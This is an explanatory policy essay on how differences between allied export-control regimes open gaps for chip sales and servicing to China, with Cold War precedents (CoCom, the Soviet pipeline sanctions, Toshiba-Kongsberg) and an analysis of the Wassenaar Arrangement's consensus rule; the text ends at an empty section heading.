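# Regulatory Arbitrage Between Allies in Chip Export Controls and AI Safety Rules

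## How export controls work and how differences between allies open gaps

Export controls are laws that require sellers to get their government's permission before sending certain goods, software, technical knowledge or services abroad. Most were written for weapons and for dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022, the United States has used them to limit China's ability to make advanced semiconductors, the chips that artificial intelligence runs on. American firms supply only part of what a chip factory needs, but much of the rest comes from the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the member states of the European Union. Their export laws differ in what they cover, when they took effect and how strictly officials apply them. Laws on the safety of AI models also differ between countries.

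Maintenance is a simple example of such a difference. An American engineer who services equipment in an advanced Chinese chip factory, or "fab", without a licence breaks US law, whether the machine is American or Dutch, while a Dutch or Japanese engineer who does the same work generally breaks no law at home. McGuire (2025), a former White House and State Department official, testified to a House subcommittee in *Protecting the Foundation* that American toolmakers had stopped all on-site and remote maintenance at such fabs, but allied firms kept staff there, including at plants of Huawei and of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker.

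US officials have known about this gap for years. In March 2024 Alan Estevez, then head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US controls on dual-use goods, said he was pressing allied governments to stop such work. Asked whether they had the legal power to do so, he said only that this was among the things "that we work through" (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a study by Allen and Goldston (2025) for the think tank CSIS, mentions an allegation that the Dutch government declined to renew the servicing licence of ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines. If so, the refusal did not end the work, since McGuire found allied engineers still on site eight months later.

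Regulatory arbitrage means lawfully using differences between jurisdictions' rules to do in one place what another forbids. A Chinese fab does this when it hires engineers from Tokyo because engineers from California may no longer come. An American toolmaker does it when it fills an order through a subsidiary in a country with looser rules. Smuggling breaks the law, often by hiding the real buyer. Allen and Goldston cite Xiamen Sophgo, a Chinese design firm that had chips made in Taiwan and passed them to Huawei, in apparent breach of US controls. Much of the trade at issue here is legal. In *Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025), the House Select Committee on the CCP traced billions of dollars in sales by the world's five largest toolmakers to Chinese firms on US government lists. The committee did not look for illegal conduct and accused no toolmaker of any.

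Backfilling happens when a supplier in one country takes over sales that another country's controls have stopped. It often accompanies arbitrage, as when a Japanese firm wins an order that an American rival may no longer fill. But an American firm that ships from its foreign subsidiary is using arbitrage without any backfilling, because it keeps the sale. A Chinese toolmaker that takes over a lost order is backfilling, though it doesn't rely on any difference between allies' laws.

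A difference in rules can also reflect an honest disagreement about policy. Liesje Schreinemacher, then Dutch trade minister, described Dutch controls in 2023 as country-neutral, with officials weighing each application by product, use, buyer and destination. German officials told Allen and Goldston that a control aimed at a single country has to go through sanctions law. A government may also think a sale is less dangerous than Washington does, or expect a ban to speed up the progress of China's own toolmakers. These differences become arbitrage only when firms and buyers exploit them.

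### Who makes what

American companies such as Nvidia design the leading AI processors but outsource the manufacturing, mainly to TSMC in Taiwan, which makes over 90 percent of the world's advanced chips, according to Allen and Goldston. South Korea has roughly half of the world's capacity to make DRAM, the working memory of computers, and its firms are the main makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips that AI processors need.

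The fabs depend on machines that print, etch, coat and inspect silicon wafers. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan hold 80 to 85 percent of the market for this equipment. ASML has about 83 percent of the market for lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with light, and the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon compete with it mainly in machines for older kinds of chip. Only ASML makes the newest generation, extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which the Dutch government has kept out of China since 2019. The previous generation, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, can still make fairly advanced chips.

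Japan makes most of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that lithography machines print on. ASML buys its lenses and mirrors from a single German supplier, Carl Zeiss SMT. The most advanced Dutch and Japanese machines also contain parts that only American firms make, and much of Washington's legal reach depends on those parts.

China depends on all of this equipment. McGuire estimates that with purely Chinese equipment a fab could probably manage only the 90-nanometre generation, which first went on sale in 2004. (Smaller numbers mean more advanced chips, and the most advanced are now around 3.) The five toolmakers also depend on China, which spent $38 billion with them in 2024, 39 percent of their worldwide revenue. Each of these governments can therefore put pressure on China by restricting exports, but its own industry would lose sales.

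### Four kinds of control

Allen and Goldston sort American export controls by what triggers them. A list-based control depends on what the item is. In October 2022, BIS added four entries to its Commerce Control List for high-performance chips and related equipment and software. An entry that applies to every buyer in a country is a countrywide control.

An end-user control depends on who receives the item. The United States uses the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may not receive specified items without a licence. SMIC has been on it since December 2020. Companies can easily get round the list by setting up a new firm under a new name. The Select Committee found that Lam may have moved sales from listed Chinese firms to substitutes that Washington listed only later. BIS responded in September 2025 with a rule that extended each listing to any company at least half owned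 by a listed one, then suspended the rule that November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps it on hold until 10 January 2027.

End-use controls depend on how an item will be used. Since October 2022, even an unlisted American tool has needed a licence if it is going to a Chinese fab to make advanced chips, which for processors meant 16 nanometres or below.

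Services controls restrict assistance, even when no controlled item changes hands. The American version, the US persons rule, binds American firms, citizens and residents wherever the equipment comes from. For decades it applied to work on weapons of mass destruction. In October 2022 BIS concluded that supporting advanced chip production in China could amount to supporting such weapons, an interpretation that no ally surveyed by Allen and Goldston shares. Within days, the Dutch company ASML told its US staff, including foreign nationals living in America, to stop serving customers in China while it worked out which fabs the rule covered, eeNews Europe reported. The rule did not bind ASML's Dutch engineers in the Netherlands. Lam and KLA withdrew American engineers from Chinese clients including YMTC, the country's top memory maker, according to the South China Morning Post.

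All of these controls formally require a licence, but their strictness depends on how officials decide applications. Under a policy of denial, officials refuse applications, so the requirement becomes a ban. A "presumption of denial" is slightly softer because an applicant may try to rebut it. The United States has generally applied that presumption to sales of controlled chips to China, while Japan's 2023 equipment controls reportedly did not include one. American practice has also been uneven, since BIS listed SMIC in 2020 with a permissive licensing policy and kept granting licences for it. Because each country decides its own applications, two allies can adopt the same control list and still leave a gap between them. Allen and Goldston note that under EU law a member state could approve every application it receives.

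### American rules that follow goods abroad

US export law would not normally cover a machine built in Asia by a non-American firm, but two rules can extend it to such machines. The Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) extends US controls to goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. The de minimis rule covers foreign-made products when controlled American parts exceed a set share of their value, normally 25 percent for goods bound for China. A $40 million machine bound for China with $6 million of controlled American parts would fall below that threshold, because the parts make up 15 percent of its value. If BIS set the threshold at zero, a single controlled part would bring the machine under US controls.

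In December 2024 BIS applied both ideas to chipmaking equipment. As McGuire explains it, the rule covers any controlled tool, and any tool going to a listed advanced fab, if the tool contains any American content or any chip made with American equipment. Every modern tool contains chips, and nobody makes chips without American technology, so nearly all such tools are covered. The immediate target was arbitrage by overseas subsidiaries of American and allied toolmakers, which had been selling to listed Chinese fabs that their parent companies could not supply. According to Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance*, the rule would also cover foreign subsidiaries that may have been trying to get around the US persons rule. American toolmakers' sales to restricted fabs slowed in the three months after the rule, which McGuire takes as a sign that it worked, though three months is a short period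 in an industry with irregular orders.

BIS exempted 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, but kept urging those two to tighten their own laws. It did not exempt South Korea, which mattered for that country's memory makers. The most important remaining gaps in equipment controls therefore exist partly because Washington has chosen not to use a power it claims.

The United States has used that power against an ally's product before. ASML's NXT:1980Di, an immersion DUV machine, did not need a Dutch licence in 2023, but Asia Times reported that a new American rule would bar its sale to Chinese fabs making high-end chips. More recently, BIS's November 2026 rule on data centres that serve Chinese-headquartered companies allows no de minimis level, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A covered American chip therefore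 stays under US control even after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a server. The Dutch cabinet regards the proposed extension of US controls to more Dutch exports as an infringement of sovereignty, according to Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango*.

### What each government's law allows

The table sets out legal powers as Allen and Goldston found them in March 2025. "WMD" stands for weapons of mass destruction.

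| | List-based | End-user | End-use | Services | Reach over foreign-made goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, including its own additions and countrywide controls | Entity List | WMD, military, advanced chips in China | WMD, advanced chips in China | FDPR, de minimis |
| European Union | Common list drawn from international regimes; no power to impose chip controls on members | None; sanctions only | WMD, military, cyber-surveillance | WMD, some military uses | None comparable |
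| Netherlands | EU list plus national additions | None | As EU | As EU | None comparable |
| Japan | International lists plus national additions | List tied to WMD; military list planned | WMD, some military uses | WMD | None comparable |
| South Korea | International lists; since August 2024, possibly items a smaller group of countries controls | List tied to UN sanctions | WMD | WMD | None comparable |

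The list-based column goes out of date fastest, because governments keep adding items. The Select Committee reported in October 2025 that the Netherlands and Japan restrict some specified tools by buyer, which seems to contradict their entries in the end-user column. The likely explanation is that officials judge each licence application separately, so they can refuse a particular fab without publishing a list of names. Such refusals cover only tools that already need a licence, whereas a US listing can cut a fab off from every American tool, old or new. The gap on services remained open in November 2026, when ASML's chief executive was still discussing withdrawal from Chinese fabs as a possibility.

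Allen and Goldston conclude from their survey that missing legal powers explain only part of the gap between allies. Japan put 23 types of equipment under control in 2023 using a statute first passed in 1949, and the Netherlands relied on a clause of EU law that had been available since 2021, so both could have acted earlier. The legal obstacle looks more real for controls on services and named buyers, because a government would have to adopt the American reading of "weapons of mass destruction" or pass a new law.

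### How much leaks

Suppose, as an invented example, that country A stops its firms from selling 50 etching machines a year to Chinese fabs, and firms in allied countries B and C supply 35 comparable ones instead. The fabs still get 70 percent as many machines as before. The control keeps 15 machines a year out of China, but A's firms lose all 50 sales, more than three for every machine kept out.

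If B joins the control and its firms had supplied 20 of the 35 machines, the leak falls to 15, or 30 percent. B gives up those 20 sales, and C's firms face less competition for the remaining orders. If they can expand, each ally that joins gives the last one more to gain by staying out. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, argues for similar reasons that the United States must acknowledge and offset the uneven costs its controls impose on allied economies.

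The figure of 35 depends on both the capacity of other toolmakers and the quality of their machines. Toolmakers can redirect output quickly when buyers are eager, as when China bought 90 of ASML's immersion DUV machines in 2024, compared with 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. If a machine from B or C produces only 80 percent as many working chips as one from A, then 35 of them produce only as many as 28 from A, and the effective leak is 56 percent. Where a machine has no substitute, as with EUV, the leak is zero however many factories other countries have.

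Estimates of backfilling are rough. McGuire cites the Select Committee's finding that ASML's and Tokyo Electron's combined revenue from Chinese companies closed to American sellers more than tripled between 2022 and 2024, while their total revenue from China grew by half. This is probably strong evidence of backfilling by Tokyo Electron, which competes directly with Lam and Applied Materials. But most of ASML's growth cannot have replaced American sales, because none of the three big American toolmakers sells lithography machines. Some of the remaining growth may be stockpiling.

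Servicing could matter more than new sales. Suppose the fabs in the example also run 200 older machines from A, and a tenth of them drop out of use each year once A's engineers stop coming. China would then lose 20 machines a year, more than the 15 new ones it is denied. If engineers from B and C can keep the old machines running, that loss falls towards zero.

People who know the industry disagree about whether China could keep its DUV machines running without ASML's help. McGuire thinks it probably could not. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, thinks others would step in. *光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转* (王, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site Guancha, quotes him as guaranteeing that somebody would service the machines under another brand as soon as ASML left, and as saying that fabs that lost other makers' service are still running. Fouquet has an obvious interest, since ASML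 expects about 20 percent of its 2026 sales to come from China (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*).

In *Lithography War*, @lithos_graphein (2026), a pseudonymous engineer with 30 years in lithography, makes a different objection to the service ban in the Senate version of the pending MATCH Act. About 350 immersion machines are running in China. Once ASML stops servicing them, the engineer argues, a Chinese toolmaker could take them apart, collect the operating data that ASML now keeps even from the fabs, and use that data to learn to build its own. In the engineer's view, a ban might work for a few years and then defeat its purpose.

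The closest thing to a test came when American firms withdrew. McGuire reports that SMIC's most advanced fab has kept operating, expanding and improving its yields (the share of chips that work) despite being cut off from all American technology. He credits allied tools and maintenance. This fits his own view and is roughly what Fouquet would predict, with allied engineers as the substitutes. The two views would lead to different predictions only if American and allied firms left the same fab together, which has not happened at the leading Chinese plants.

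## The Cold War embargo: CoCom, the Soviet gas pipeline and the Toshiba machines

The Western allies faced most of these problems during the Cold War, when they tried to keep strategic technology from the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). CoCom began work in Paris on 1 January 1950 with seven members: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined within months, Portugal, Greece, Turkey and Japan by 1953, and Spain in the 1980s. CoCom closed in 1994, and the looser Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it two years later.

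CoCom was not based on a treaty. The US Office of Technology Assessment (1979), in *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, doubted that any written agreement had ever existed, and thought the members had promised each other to follow decisions they made unanimously. The informality suited the members. West German officials told the Office that a formal organisation would probably collapse, because France, for one, would refuse to acknowledge it publicly.

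### How CoCom worked

The members kept three shared lists, covering munitions, nuclear materials and dual-use industrial goods. They argued mostly about the industrial list, which had three tiers. Members agreed not to sell first-tier goods to the bloc without CoCom's permission. They could sell second-tier goods up to a set quantity, and third-tier goods if they monitored the use and reported the sale. The embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, then shrank to 118 by July 1958 as tensions eased and European members pressed for more trade.

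A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed item applied to its own government, which could ask CoCom for an exception. Delegates met every week to consider these requests, and a single objection could block one. In 1977 CoCom considered 1,087 requests and rejected 31, with the United States objecting in 30 of those cases. A government could also go ahead after a refusal by citing its national interest, and governments had done so about a dozen times in 30 years. More often, governments avoided submitting awkward cases to CoCom.

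Each government wrote the shared list into its own law, issued its own licences and prosecuted its own firms. CoCom could not punish anyone. The United States had some leverage at first, because the Battle Act of 1951 allowed it to cut off aid to countries that sold embargoed goods to the bloc. In 1949 American aid to Western Europe was worth more than three times Western Europe's trade with the East, but by 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. Washington never cut off any country's aid under the Act.

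The same list therefore produced different results in different countries. In 1976 the Cyril Bath Company, an American toolmaker, applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government refused, then changed its mind because similar presses were available from France, and took the case to CoCom. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) reports that France had exported such machines without asking CoCom. CoCom still rejected the American application, because the French never admitted to the sales.

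American controls that went beyond the shared list also gave business to allies. When President Carter stopped Sperry-Univac from selling a computer to the Soviet news agency Tass in 1978, the contract eventually went to a French firm. French officials complained to the Office of Technology Assessment that American multinationals avoided the stricter American controls by supplying the Soviet bloc from European subsidiaries, with the help of European credit. American chip-equipment makers later used subsidiaries in a similar way to supply Chinese fabs.

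Some of the unevenness arose because countries read the rules differently in good faith. The National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* (1987) found that when a rule was unclear, American firms tended to refuse an order or apply for a licence, while foreign firms were more likely to ship. Few members investigated customers before or after a sale. Staffing also differed. Wrubel counts six officials overseeing export licences in Norway and 34 inspectors for CoCom rules in Japan, against 488 people in the US Commerce Department's licensing office. The Norwegian and Japanese offices handled the licences in the Toshiba affair.

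### The Soviet gas pipeline, 1981–82

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union was building a 3,000-mile pipeline to carry gas from the Urengoi field in Siberia to Western Europe. The Reagan administration feared that the allies would come to depend on Soviet gas and that Moscow would spend the proceeds on Western technology. The Europeans wanted to rely less on OPEC oil and to win work on the pipeline. *Soviet Gas Pipeline* (Hardt and Gold, 1982), a briefing for the US Congress, reported that equipment orders for this and other Soviet pipelines might reach $10–15 billion in the first half of the decade.

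After Poland's government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan banned American sales of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. General Electric lost a $175 million order for rotors and other parts that British, Italian and German firms needed for the pipeline's compressor stations. Caterpillar lost its sales of pipelaying machines. Within five weeks, Japan's Export-Import Bank had cleared the Japanese firm Komatsu to complete a sale of similar machines. Komatsu's contracts came to 900 machines.

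West Germany had promised not to undermine the American sanctions. Its economics minister, Otto Lambsdorff, said in January 1982 that the promise covered only new contracts and contracts with an American firm as prime contractor. General Electric was a subcontractor on the German compressor deal, so the deal could go ahead if another company made the rotors. A French company, Alsthom-Atlantique, held a General Electric licence to make them.

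To close that gap, Reagan extended the ban on 18 June 1982 to foreign subsidiaries of American firms and to foreign firms producing under American licences. Like today's Foreign Direct Product Rule, the order covered American technology used in other countries, and the comparison has come up again in the debate over the MATCH Act.

The European Community's foreign ministers said within days that the order violated international law. In July France told its companies to deliver on schedule. Britain used its Protection of Trading Interests Act of 1980 to order four companies, including John Brown Engineering, to honour their contracts. Dresser France's parent company in Dallas told it to stop work, but the French government used a 1959 law to requisition its services and make it finish 21 compressors. When a ship left Le Havre in late August with the first three, Washington barred Dresser France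 and the French manufacturer Creusot-Loire from receiving any American goods, services or technology.

In September, on the advice of the secretaries of state, commerce and the treasury, the administration narrowed the penalties to American oil and gas equipment and technology. It imposed this milder version on Italian, British and West German companies as they shipped their own orders. Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November, less than five months after extending the ban.

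Reagan presented the lifting of the pipeline sanctions as the result of a deal with the allies. According to the Reagan Library's transcript (1982) of his radio address, they had committed to approve no new Soviet gas contracts while they studied alternatives, to strengthen controls on strategic goods, and to monitor financial dealings with Moscow. President Mitterrand denied that France had joined "what is perhaps not even an agreement", as quoted in NZPA-Reuter's *France remains apart from gasline accord*. The UK Parliament's *Soviet pipeline sanctions* records that Margaret Thatcher welcomed both the outcome of the talks and the end of what she called heavy penalties on British firms.

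The allies did tighten their controls over the next few years. By 1985 CoCom had added some machine tools, semiconductor manufacturing equipment and software to its list. But ministers had started reviewing the list in January 1982, five months before Reagan's order against European firms, so the order probably had little to do with the additions. It also had little effect on the pipeline. The administration had predicted a delay of up to two years, but the line opened in 1984, the year the Soviets had planned.

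The Heritage Foundation's *Resisting Pipeline Pressures* made a serious argument for the sanctions. European firms had earlier agreements with American companies that restricted technology transfers, so a firm that ignored the ban to keep its promise to Moscow would break its promise to the American supplier. But some of the administration's own lawyers thought US export law could not justify blocking the European contracts, according to Senate testimony cited in *Reagan Pipeline Sanctions* (2017).

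The allies had also never agreed to withhold gas equipment. After martial law began, Washington proposed adding oil and gas equipment to the CoCom list. The National Academies found that initiatives of this kind usually met resistance. The American position had also changed quickly. In March 1980 Washington had asked CoCom to stop granting exceptions for the Soviet Union, with an escape clause for items that protected Western access to vital commodities. The example given at the time, according to the CIA's *Papers for SIG-IEP Circulation*, was a computer to regulate the flow of gas on an earlier Soviet pipeline.

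### Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg

The next major dispute was over machines that CoCom clearly restricted. King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg case* explains that members could not sell machine tools with three or more independent axes of movement to the Soviet bloc. Machines with more axes can cut more complicated shapes, including the blades of a quiet submarine propeller. The Soviet navy wanted such blades because John Walker, an American sailor spying for Moscow, had revealed how well the US Navy could track Soviet submarines by their noise.

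In 1980, according to Wrubel, a Soviet trading organisation approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow. Wako Koeki brought in Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics group Toshiba. In 1981 Toshiba Machine agreed to supply four nine-axis milling machines, each worth $4–5 million. Kongsberg Trade, part of a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, supplied the computers that controlled them. The companies told their governments that the machines had two axes and were going to a civilian plant in Leningrad, and both governments approved the exports.

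The sale was illegal from the start, so it was not regulatory arbitrage, but weak national enforcement made it easy. Japan's trade ministry, MITI, was solely responsible for export licensing, and none of its inspectors questioned the application. Japanese press reports alleged that a MITI memo had advised Toshiba Machine on ways around the rules. Engineers from Japan and Norway went to the Soviet Union six times to install the machines. In 1984 Toshiba Machine sold four more, this time with five axes.

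Officials gave conflicting accounts of how the secret came out. Japanese officials said a Wako Koeki manager, Kazuo Kumagai, wrote to CoCom in December 1985 after nobody would pay for his silence. Pentagon officials said they had worked it out from a series of clues. The public learned of it in April 1987 from a Detroit newspaper.

American estimates of the damage were large. One Pentagon official said that the Soviets had gained seven to ten years in propeller development, and that the United States would need to spend $25–30 billion over 15 to 20 years to counter the gain. Another estimate put the cost of modifying American detection equipment at more than $10 billion. Senator Jesse Helms said that the range at which NATO could hear Soviet submarines had fallen from 200 miles to 10.

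Japan disputed the American account, and there are reasons to treat the figures cautiously. Wrubel notes that the Soviet Union was also improving its submarines through its own work. American officials first thought the nine-axis machines had made the submarine propellers, then decided it was the five-axis ones. If it was the five-axis machines, any quieting before their sale in 1984 had another cause.

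The machines contained no American goods or technology, so US export law did not cover the sale, and Congress instead threatened to restrict the companies' access to the American market. In June 1987 the Senate voted to ban imports from the whole Toshiba and Kongsberg groups for two to five years. The administration opposed the ban, fearing that other countries would retaliate and that CoCom would suffer. Large American companies that bought Toshiba components also lobbied against it. The trade act Congress passed in 1988 was milder. For three years, it banned imports from the two subsidiaries at fault and barred their parent companies only from selling to the US government.

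By then Japan had already barred Toshiba Machine, in May 1987, from all trade with the Soviet bloc for a year. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned, and two Toshiba Machine employees had been arrested. Tokyo then amended its 1949 Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Control Law, which it used again in 2023 to control chipmaking equipment. The maximum prison term for violations rose from three years to five, and the government could now ban an offender from trading for three years instead of one. MITI planned to increase its CoCom inspectors from 34 to 80. The Center for Information on Security Trade Control (CISTEC), a non-profit that helps companies follow the rules, was founded in 1989.

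After the Toshiba affair, Norway closed Kongsberg Trade and drafted a stricter law. CoCom met in 1988 to restore confidence. Tech Insider's *West Tightens Technology-Export Rules But Shortens List of Controlled Products* describes how members agreed on tighter rules while freeing some less advanced computers from control. Many members had already told the National Academies that the control list was too long to enforce. Nearly three years after the affair, a second National Academies study found that Japan's controls were far more rigorous than at any earlier time.

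### Why pressure worked on Japan

The simplest explanation is that Toshiba Machine had broken a rule its government accepted, while the pipeline firms had not. Japan's conduct supports this. In 1982 a Japanese state bank helped Komatsu sell machines that only the United States had embargoed, but in 1987 Japan punished Toshiba Machine for a sale that broke Japanese law.

An agreed rule still had to be enforced, however. France suffered no reported penalty for selling the presses in the Cyril Bath case. Wrubel writes that until the Toshiba affair, Washington overlooked its allies' evasions for fear of breaking up CoCom. The Toshiba sale was harder to overlook because it was public and concerned submarines.

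Money may also have mattered. Toshiba sold about $2.3 billion of goods a year in the United States, more than a hundred times the price of the four nine-axis machines. The pipeline was worth far more to European industry, and Washington soon reduced the penalties. But the first penalties on French companies were severe, and the French government still made them deliver. In 1987 neither Japan nor Norway had any reason to defend a sale that its own licensing officials had approved on the basis of false documents.

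Washington also asked for much less the second time. In 1982 it wanted European governments to give up orders, jobs and an energy policy they had chosen. By 1987 the milling machines had been in Soviet hands for years, and Japan could satisfy most American demands by enforcing a rule it had already accepted. Two episodes are too few to tell how much each difference mattered. Embarrassment at home might have pushed Japan to reform even without the threat from Congress.

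## The Wassenaar Arrangement and the workarounds to its veto

In November 1993 CoCom's members agreed to replace it. After two years of talks, many of them in the Dutch town of Wassenaar, they brought in Russia, Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia, whose territory the embargo had once targeted. The Wassenaar Arrangement began operating in 1996 with 33 members and now has 42, including the United States, Japan, South Korea, India, Turkey, Russia and every EU state except Cyprus.

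The arrangement covers conventional weapons and related dual-use goods, including chips and chipmaking equipment. Neither Taiwan nor China is a member. China applied in the 2000s, but according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, its application stalled because members still had concerns about its record on weapons proliferation.

### What the members promise

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement keep two common lists, one of munitions with about 300 entries and one of dual-use goods with more than 1,000 (Griffiths, *Wassenaar Arrangement Updates*, 2020). Under the founding text, the Initial Elements (*Basic Documents*, 2015), they undertake to control everything on both lists, but each government does so through its own law and at its own discretion, and nobody can penalise one that falls short. A footnote recorded that Russia and Ukraine saw the dual-use list as a reference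 list, and it included France until 2009.

Each government also has sole responsibility for its own licences. If Germany refuses a licence for an advanced laser bound for a non-member country, Italy can approve an almost identical sale a year later without breaking any commitment, whereas in CoCom a single delegation could have stopped the sale. If the laser is one of about 170 entries on the Sensitive List, Italy must tell the other members, preferably within 30 days and at the latest within 60, so they may hear of the sale only after the laser has been delivered. For the other dual-use entries, Italy need not report the approval.

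The members also agreed that the arrangement would not be "directed against any state or group of states", whereas American chip controls since 2022 have been aimed at China. Even if all 42 governments agreed to list a new etching machine, Washington could refuse every Chinese order while another member approved them all, and both would be following the rules.

Members make all decisions by consensus, including those on the control lists and new members, at a plenary that normally meets once a year. The founding text has criteria for joining but no procedure for expelling a member. The Arms Control Association, an American policy group, traces many of the arrangement's difficulties to a disagreement over whether it should be more than a place to exchange information.

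### From proposal to national law

A change to the dual-use list starts as a proposal from one government, usually after its experts have consulted industry. The experts have to show that the item matters to military capability and that they can describe it in objective technical terms. They also have to consider whether countries outside the arrangement already sell it, since a control is of little use if buyers can go elsewhere. The Experts Group, made up of specialists from the member states, reviews the proposals during the year. In 2019 it considered 288 papers containing 102 proposals, and members agreed on about 52 percent of the proposals. The plenary adopts the agreed changes in early December, and each government then has to put them into its own law.

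One recent control took more than 11 months to pass from the Wassenaar plenary into EU law. The plenary of 4–5 December 2024 added technology for producing the metal powders used in high-performance 3D printing to the control lists, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024). The European Commission adopted an update reflecting that year's decisions on 8 September 2025. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* explains that the European Parliament and the Council then had two months to object, so the update was published only on 14 November. It took effect the next day.

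The negotiations before a plenary are confidential, so outsiders cannot date the original proposal. If a government submitted it in January 2024 and the experts settled it in one year, the process took about 22 months. If the experts had needed a second year, the item would have gone to the December 2025 plenary and then into the EU update that the Commission announced in September 2026. Another two months for objections would have brought the total to almost three years. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* similarly estimates that adding a technology can take up to three years. By comparison, BIS issued its chip controls, strengthened them and extended them to foreign-made equipment in the 26 months from October 2022.

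When some governments adopt the agreed changes faster than the EU, exporters in one Wassenaar country need a licence for an item that exporters in another can ship freely for some months. These temporary gaps close without further negotiation, unlike gaps caused by a failure to agree.

### Russia's veto

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Western officials have blamed Moscow for most of those failures. The European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) said only that Russia was "reported" to have blocked important controls on emerging technologies, citing testimony to the US Senate by Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official. The European Commission (2025) blamed Russia's behaviour outright when explaining why its 2025 update contained few agreed changes. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, which covers 2025, also attributes the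 failure of several proposed additions to a Russian veto.

Russia has an obvious motive to block additions to the control list. After its invasion of Ukraine, the EU and its partners restricted dual-use exports to Russia, so a longer list would probably add to the goods it cannot buy. CSIS adds that Moscow values its seat for the status and as a way to keep the arrangement from being turned against it.

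The plenaries' announcements are consistent with a selective veto. In 2024, members agreed on rules for metal powders and sub-orbital spacecraft. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), in December 2025 they updated or clarified entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, and removed some temperature sensors that no longer had military significance. Neither announcement mentions a new control on quantum computers or advanced chips, which many members were by then controlling on their own.

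Russia's war can't explain all of this. In 2019, members rejected or failed to settle nearly half of the proposals. The pandemic then kept the plenary from meeting until 30 November 2022, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022), so the arrangement had a backlog before the veto became its main problem.

### Intrusion software: one list, seven years apart

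Members can also differ widely after they agree on a list. The December 2013 plenary added two kinds of surveillance technology to the dual-use list. The first was equipment that collects and analyses traffic across large internet networks. The second was tools for creating, delivering and controlling "intrusion software", meaning programs that get past a device's defences to extract data or change how the device runs. France and Britain had pressed for the controls after reports that European companies had sold such systems to governments that spied on dissidents.

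The EU put both entries into its common list at the end of 2014. In May 2015 BIS published a draft American rule, and security researchers and software companies objected in hundreds of comments. Researchers who find a flaw in a program often send working attack code to colleagues and to the program's maker, sometimes in another country. The objectors feared that the draft might require a licence for each exchange, and for routine tests of a company's own network. BIS shelved the draft, and American delegates went back to Vienna to renegotiate the text. The plenary of December 2017 exempted the disclosure of vulnerabilities and the response to cyber incidents. BIS issued a rule in October 2021, which took effect in March 2022, more than seven years after the European one.

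During those years a German company selling intrusion tools to a foreign police force needed a licence under the 2013 entries, but an American competitor did not. The practical difference was smaller because many of these products contain encryption, which the United States already controlled. EU officials also applied the same entry differently over time. Italy gave the Milan firm Hacking Team a blanket licence covering many countries, then withdrew it in 2016.

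In this case the United States was the ally with the looser rule. Its delay did some good, because the researchers' objections persuaded every member to amend the text. When a government holds back from a common control, it can be hard to tell for the first few years whether it is protecting its exporters or has noticed a mistake.

### The arithmetic of consensus

Suppose each of Wassenaar's 42 members accepts a proposal with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that all of them accept it is 0.95^42, or about 12 percent. For a group of three, it is about 86 percent. This is the simplest argument for leaving Wassenaar and working with a few key suppliers.

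If the 42 members had decided independently in 2019, each would have had to accept about 98.5 percent of proposals for 52 percent to be agreed. Governments may be much more agreeable than the example assumes, but part of the explanation is certainly that they don't decide independently. Delegates spend the year rewording proposals until objectors accept them, and 26 of the 42 members belong to the EU, which draws its own common list from the result.

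The case for working around Russia depends on refusals being concentrated in that one member. Under the first calculation, which treats members' decisions as independent, removing one member raises the chance of agreement only from 11.6 to 12.2 percent, so expelling Russia would hardly be worth the trouble. But suppose the other 41 members would jointly accept a chip proposal 80 percent of the time, while Russia accepts only one such proposal in ten, whatever the others think. The chance of agreement is then 8 percent with Russia as a member and 80 percent without it.

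The assumption also overstates the chance that repeated attempts will succeed. If members' decisions each year were independent of the previous year's, a proposal with a 12 percent chance would pass within three years about 31 percent of the time, but a government that objects for strategic reasons will object again the next year.

The 0.95 acceptance probability may also be too high for members of a small group. The members of a supplier coalition are the countries whose firms would lose the sales, so each may be harder to persuade than a government with no such industry. If each of three suppliers accepts with probability 0.8, all three agree 51 percent of the time, about the same rate as Wassenaar's full membership in 2019. The three could still act faster because they need not wait for a December plenary. But their agreement leaves the other 39 members free to sell. That hardly matters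 for EUV lithography machines, which only one company makes, but it matters a great deal for lasers or machine tools.

### What would be lost without it

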